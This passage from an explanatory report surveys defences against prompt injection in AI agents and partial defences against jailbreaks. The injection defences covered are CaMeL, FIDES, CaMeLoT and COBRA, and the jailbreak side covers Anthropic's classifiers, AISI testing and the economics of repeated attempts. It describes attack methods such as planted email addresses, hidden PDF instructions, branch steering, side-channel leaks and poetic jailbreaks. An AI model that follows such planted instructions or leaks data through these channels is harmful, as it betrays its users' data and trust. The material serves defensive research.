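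In the example, `address` comes from `emails`, which anyone can write to, so it is untrusted. A sensible policy for `send_file` requires a trusted recipient or the user's approval. The interpreter therefore stops, shows the user the address, and sends the file only if the user approves.

The interpreter would also stop if the address really were Bob's, because it records only that the address came from an email. The user could avoid the question by typing the address into the request, and the designers could avoid it by treating the company's address book as trusted. Because the policy doesn't try to recognise attacks, cleverer wording doesn't help an attacker get past it, but the user might still approve an address that looks like Bob's.

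### Lost tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated assistant that Nasr and colleagues also used, with comparable task performance. Estimates of the share of ordinary tasks it completes vary. Tallam and Miller (2025) cite 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, while the revised version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

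Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. In 22 of the others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, with or without the extension, and in 17 both versions blocked the plan. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks failed because of CaMeL. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but it can't complete a task that the policies forbid.

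Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this category, but 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behaviour a defence against planted instructions has to restrict.

### Losing permissions while reading

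FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, doesn't need a complete plan. The model still chooses one step at a time, but the software keeps a label for everything the model has read. The label has two parts:

- Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. One untrusted item makes the whole conversation untrusted.
- Confidentiality is the set of people who may read the information. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text based on both:

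$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}.$$

The software checks two rules before it runs a tool. First, it allows a consequential action only if the conversation and the tool's arguments are trusted. Second, it allows information to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Designers can relax the rules for a particular tool, for example by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but not its contents.

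With these labels alone, an assistant would lose permission to send files as soon as it read its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted items under names that the model can use without seeing the contents, much as CaMeL does. If the model needs information about a hidden item, it can query a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no. An attacker who controls the answer has one bit of influence over the plan. With ten questions, the attacker could choose among up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations of answers, so designers need to limit the number of questions too.

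Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The percentages are for ordinary tasks without attacks, and the last column is from a separate test with planted instructions:

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Policies, but nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
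| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With GPT-4o, the average share of tasks completed across the four groups fell from 84% to 50%, which is a large loss, although Costa and colleagues call it modest. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's confusion about the named variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks than in these tests.

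The zeros mean that no attack violated the policies, though attacks may still have had some effect. AgentDojo originally counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after checking by hand. They discounted attacks that the policies had blocked, but also actions that the policies allowed and attacks that only changed a text.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

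Many assistants do only one job and can use something simpler than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, of which CaMeL is an example of the fifth:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless the attack is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
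| Map-reduce | An isolated model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | The values in the program, unless a policy stops them |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action that the model chose before the removal |

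Map-reduce can make an attack pointless by restricting what each model reports. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate, isolated model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to trick its model into reporting that it is an invoice, so that the file is sent to accounts, but the attacker could have achieved the same thing by submitting an invoice.

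A short list of permitted tools is less reassuring. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant whose plan allows only searching for files and moving them could still move sensitive files to a public drive. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, similarly warned that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on them (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

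### What exactly is guaranteed?

If its interpreter and policies are correct and the user's request is trustworthy, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan and that no tool call goes ahead against the policies. Costa and colleagues give a formal definition of what labels like those in FIDES can enforce, called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of all the stored data that look identical to an outsider, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the actions in one run of the agent. Explicit secrecy requires that

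$$d_1 =_L d_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means that the public parts are the same. In other words, the actions never copy a secret into a place where outsiders can see it.

The definition keeps $g$ fixed, although a secret can also affect which actions the agent takes. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget is above a million, the email's arrival reveals that the budget is above a million, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing all of them would effectively require banning publicly visible actions after the agent has read anything secret. Their model also doesn't cover timing.

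*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this choice, arguing that an agent can leak information efficiently through which actions it takes. It proves a stronger property that covers these leaks and accounts for the randomness of language models, but does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes.

Tallam and Miller of SentinelAI describe similar side channels in CaMeL. If a program uses a loop to fetch a web page a secret number of times, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the server's log. A number between 0 and 999 reveals about ten bits this way. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit. Tallam and Miller propose capping how many times such loops can run, merging repeated requests, and blocking state-changing actions inside loops whose length depends on a secret.

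### False summaries, bad policies and tired users

The attacker in the example also wanted the assistant to leave an email out of the summary. This can work under both CaMeL and FIDES, because the quarantined model writes the summary and the system is supposed to show it to the user. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the text of an outgoing message to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of untrusted emails.

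A false text can also lead the user to carry out the attack. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If a model's summary of the PDF includes the instruction, the user may obey it. They suggest screening the output for such instructions, but a screening model can also make mistakes.

Somebody also has to write the policies, and it is easy to miss something. *SPA* (2026), which presents another information-flow system, says that detailed policies for individual tools can express more than simple rules about labels, but that security then depends on every policy being correct and complete. For example, a calendar tool that emails an invitation to every guest can send data out of a company, but a policy writer might not think of it as an email tool. Tallam and Miller expect this problem to grow in organisations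 with hundreds of tools, and recommend keeping common rules in one place.

Wrong labels can do the same damage as wrong policies. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a detector finds no planted instructions in it, and warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fools the detector would get the document labeled as trusted.

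Asking the user for approval makes a person responsible for part of the system's security. Debenedetti and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge that balancing security against "user fatigue" is hard, because people who see too many requests start to approve everything. Even a careful user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a reply with sensitive data hidden in invisible characters.

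CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. If the user pastes in text from an attacker's web page, the privileged model reads it as part of the request and may write the attacker's instructions into the plan.

### Fake buttons and whole plans

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because such an agent can't know in advance what a page will show, the privileged model writes a plan with branches for different situations, and a separate model looks at the screen to choose the branch. An attacker can't add a branch, but can use a fake button to lead the agent into a dangerous one already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering and presents it as a problem that protecting the plan doesn't solve.

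*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) presents a defence called COBRA that checks web requests and tool calls. With an approved map of a website, COBRA can allow one operation and block another on the same site, which a simple list of permitted sites cannot do. The paper reports that COBRA doesn't control values that never appear in a request, judge the meaning of free text, or cover applications that communicate in other ways. An agent that enters an unforeseen branch may also keep permissions meant for another part of the task.

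CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve it or pass it on". An attacker could exploit this by getting an agent to skip a necessary step. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and checks each rule against them before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

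Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe plans for an assistant in a computer security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. Because CaMeLoT checks plans in advance, it could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts that the system learns only while it runs, such as who can open a shared file at that moment.

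### Will anyone eliminate prompt injection?

The NCSC and OpenAI both doubt that a system can be secure when the model inside it can be fooled. In a December 2025 NCSC post, David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. The post recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model and that limit what the system can do. It also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

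OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later in a post about its Atlas browser, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The post compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Debenedetti and colleagues also say in their own paper that CaMeL has not solved the problem.

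Fogel still described it as unsolved in June 2026, for the same reason David C gave. Poireault also reports two rules of thumb for designers. Willison warns against giving an agent the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these in any session without human approval. Fogel considers both rules helpful but incomplete, because some attacks work with only two of the three. For instance, an agent that can't communicate with outsiders might still follow a planted instruction to delete the user's files.

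These statements are expert judgements about current language models, and nobody has proved that a future design couldn't separate instructions from data. David C is more immediately worried that companies will build today's models into most of their software before they limit what those models can do. Something similar happened with SQL injection on websites, where break-ins and data leaks continued for a decade before safer defaults made such attacks rare.

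## What is a partial defence worth against a persistent attacker?

A partial defence is worth a great deal when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker, and very little when they don't. A guardrail that stops 99% of attempts will almost certainly fail against someone who can try 500 times. The same guardrail defeats most attackers if they can lose access after a failed attempt.

### The arithmetic of trying again

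Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Halving $p$ only about doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs for the same chance of success.

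Now suppose that each failed attempt also has a probability $b$ of ending the attacker's access, for instance because the provider closes the account. An attacker who fails but keeps the account is back where they started, so the overall chance of success $P$ satisfies

$$P = p + (1-p)(1-b)P, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P = \frac{p}{p+b(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $b = 10\%$, $P$ is about 9%. On average, the attacker gets only nine attempts before succeeding or losing the account.

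Most of this protection disappears if the attacker can open more accounts. With ten accounts, the chance of success is back up to 62%. Likewise, if 30 people each use one account, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If 1% of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest have no chance, the average success rate is still 1%, but a typical attacker gains nothing by trying 100 times. But attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each later one adds another 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is then 73%, compared with 5% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1%. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues also used failed attempts to improve later ones.

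### Layers with the same hole

Developers often use several guardrails together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can cover the holes in another. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

But suppose 5% of attacks use a code that none of the layers can decode. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, about 5% get past all three, fifty times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

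How much the attacker can see also matters. Suppose beating any one layer takes 100 attempts on average. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about a million attempts to beat three independent layers by luck. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped each attempt can work on one layer at a time and may need only about 300.

### Thousands of hours against Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented partial defence against jailbreaks. They are additional models that monitor a conversation and block it if it seems to involve dangerous work, mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block.

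Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a field. They reason that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't check whether an answer is right, so getting one answer would help little. An attacker who needed eight answers and had a 1% chance per attempt of getting each one separately would need 800 attempts on average, whereas a universal jailbreak would get most or all of them with one method.

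Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to the company's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One participant seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered.

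The prototype was too expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Some of the jailbreak prompts were designed to get around classifiers, but all were fixed in advance, so the 4.4% does not measure success by attackers who adapt to the defence.

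In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

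Finding a universal jailbreak took less than 3,700 hours of work, since most of those hours went into other people's attempts, and the whole contest lasted only a week. Anthropic also points out that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

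### Cheaper filters, and perhaps stronger ones

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next version and compared four designs by the number of high-risk flaws that paid testers found. A flaw was high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Extra computing, older design = 100 |
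|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap check, then a better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in computing overhead is impressive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts what remains at about 1% of the compute needed to run the model. The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the older design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer requests than the final one.

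The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found very few flaws. If the final system were no better than the older design, they would find between three and four flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The four designs also did not all guard the same model, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the bounty rules during testing. The final system is probably more robust than the older one, but the table is weak evidence for how much.

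Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether their layers miss the same attacks. The final system's first check takes little compute and reads the model's internal activity, while its second is a separate language model that reads the text. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, scores from these two kinds of check were less correlated than scores from two separate language models. Combining the two kinds stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, while combining two language models helped only a little. This is good evidence that adding a different kind of layer works better than adding another of the same kind. But these attacks were not adapted to beat both checks.

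Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Without a jailbreak, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that disguised the request and the answer, it got 32.3% and 49% right. A guardrail that forces attackers to use such disguises can therefore make the answers less accurate even when it fails to block them. But one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, so better disguises are probably possible.

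No tester in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two designs in the table. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find some for the third design.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests guardrails for several leading companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but the effort required changed. In tests concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes and an already public attack to jailbreak one model. For another, released six months later, it took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

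Protection varies widely between types of harm and between models. Xander Davies, a member of the testing team, gives rough figures in a talk (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to investment in guardrails, not to smarter models. According to AISI, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public contest.

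Davies acknowledges that hours are an imperfect measure, because they depend on who is attacking and what they already know. They still show real progress. But if an expert charges $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, which would not deter a well-funded group. Finding a skilled person willing to carry out the attack may be the greater obstacle.

### Making an attack a bad investment

Apostol Vassilev, whose theorem about guardrails does not show that they must fail, gives practical advice that doesn't depend on the theorem. In the announcement by NIST, he says that the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. If each attempt costs an attacker $c$ and a success is worth $V$, an attack pays on average only if

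$$\frac{c}{p} < V.$$

If each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs the attacker $100 on average. To protect something worth $5,000 to the attacker, the defender has to reduce the success rate below 1 in 5,000 or make each attempt more expensive. Banning accounts makes attempts more expensive because each one puts an account at risk.

Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev notes that updates work because an attack that beats the old rules may fail against the new ones. Limiting what a deceived agent can do helps contain the damage from attacks that succeed.

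The speed of an update matters as much as its quality. Suppose an exploit costs $10,000 to find and earns the attacker $1,000 a day. If the defender blocks it after 5 days, the attacker loses $5,000. If blocking it takes 30 days, the attacker makes $20,000 in profit. Rapid response can therefore deter attackers even if the original guardrail was not very strong.

But defenders have to learn about an attack before they can respond to it. One way is to pay for reports. Gray Swan's relaunched red teaming contest offers $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). OpenAI started a public reward programme for safety problems in March 2026. It covers hidden text that hijacks an agent but not ordinary jailbreaks, though the company sometimes runs private programmes for jailbreaks involving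 particular harms, such as biological risks (Help Net Security, 2026, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*).

OpenAI's public programme accepts agent hijackings only if they work at least half the time. This threshold saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries.

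Quick fixes can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. After somebody reported a way around the guardrails of Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic added a new classifier and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had attacked the model's guardrails for thousands of hours in total before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but that many users complained the guardrails blocked too much. If every new attack leads to a broader filter, the number of harmless requests flagged can keep growing.

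An update may also block only the wording someone reported. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy got past the guardrails of 31 systems by writing their requests as poetry. More broadly, it says that when developers close one loophole, another opens, and that some people keep the jailbreaks they find secret so that companies can't fix them.

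### When a higher price is not enough

The economic argument works best for harms that are limited and frequent, such as fraud. If a guardrail cuts the number of successful frauds by 90%, it prevents about 90% of the damage. With a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a single success may be intolerable. Reducing the chance of success from 63% to 9% is a large improvement, but a 9% chance of catastrophe is still not safe. Some attackers also don't care about profit, and a state can pay far more than a criminal. For harms like these, a provider needs barriers outside the model, or may have to withhold the dangerous ability.

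Attackers can also share an exploit. If $m$ people can use it, the attack pays whenever $c/p$ is less than $mV$. An exploit that costs $10,000 loses money for one person who would gain $500 from it, but it is profitable if 100 people would each gain that much. A market for shared exploits already exists. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool for breaking into computer systems on jailbroken Claude models. Buyers of such a tool don't need to know how to jailbreak anything. Vassilev adds that when hackers find a flaw in one company's system, somebody soon exploits it in another system with the same weakness.

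Rapid response and bans require the defender to control the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor the users, close their accounts or recall the copies. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any additional filters. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for open models that work with proteins, but warned that further training by a user might undo the protection.

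Open models also limit how long guardrails on closed ones can protect people. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays that short, even a perfect guardrail on a closed model delays the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", and it is useful if defenders spend it preparing, for example by fixing the software flaws that the new models can find.

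AI also makes attacks easier. In February 2026, a month after *Constitutional Classifiers++*, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do the searching, hours of human effort no longer measure how hard a system is to attack. These programs will probably keep improving, since agents devised new attack algorithms in *Claudini*. Defenders can automate their own searches and updates too, and it isn't clear which side gains more. But a guardrail that took a lot of effort to beat last year may take little now, so companies need to repeat their tests with current tools.

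### What law and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It mentions adversarial examples and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The law therefore allows for some attacks succeeding and doesn't require a complete defence. The article itself sets no maximum success rate for attacks and no minimum amount of testing.

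A system is "high-risk" mainly because of its purpose, such as selecting job applicants or controlling a safety function in a machine. Article 15 usually does not cover general-purpose chatbots, but another part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with attacks.

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. An amending law delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

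In 2025, the US agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev et al.). It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it describes known defences and their limits. It is voluntary guidance with no pass or fail standard. It is useful in practice because it gives developers and testers the same terms for describing a threat model.

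The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a non-binding assessment of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that guardrails are improving but still have significant limitations. Users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The report describes using several layers of protection as a way to make systems more robust, and warns that developers can't recall open-weight models after release.
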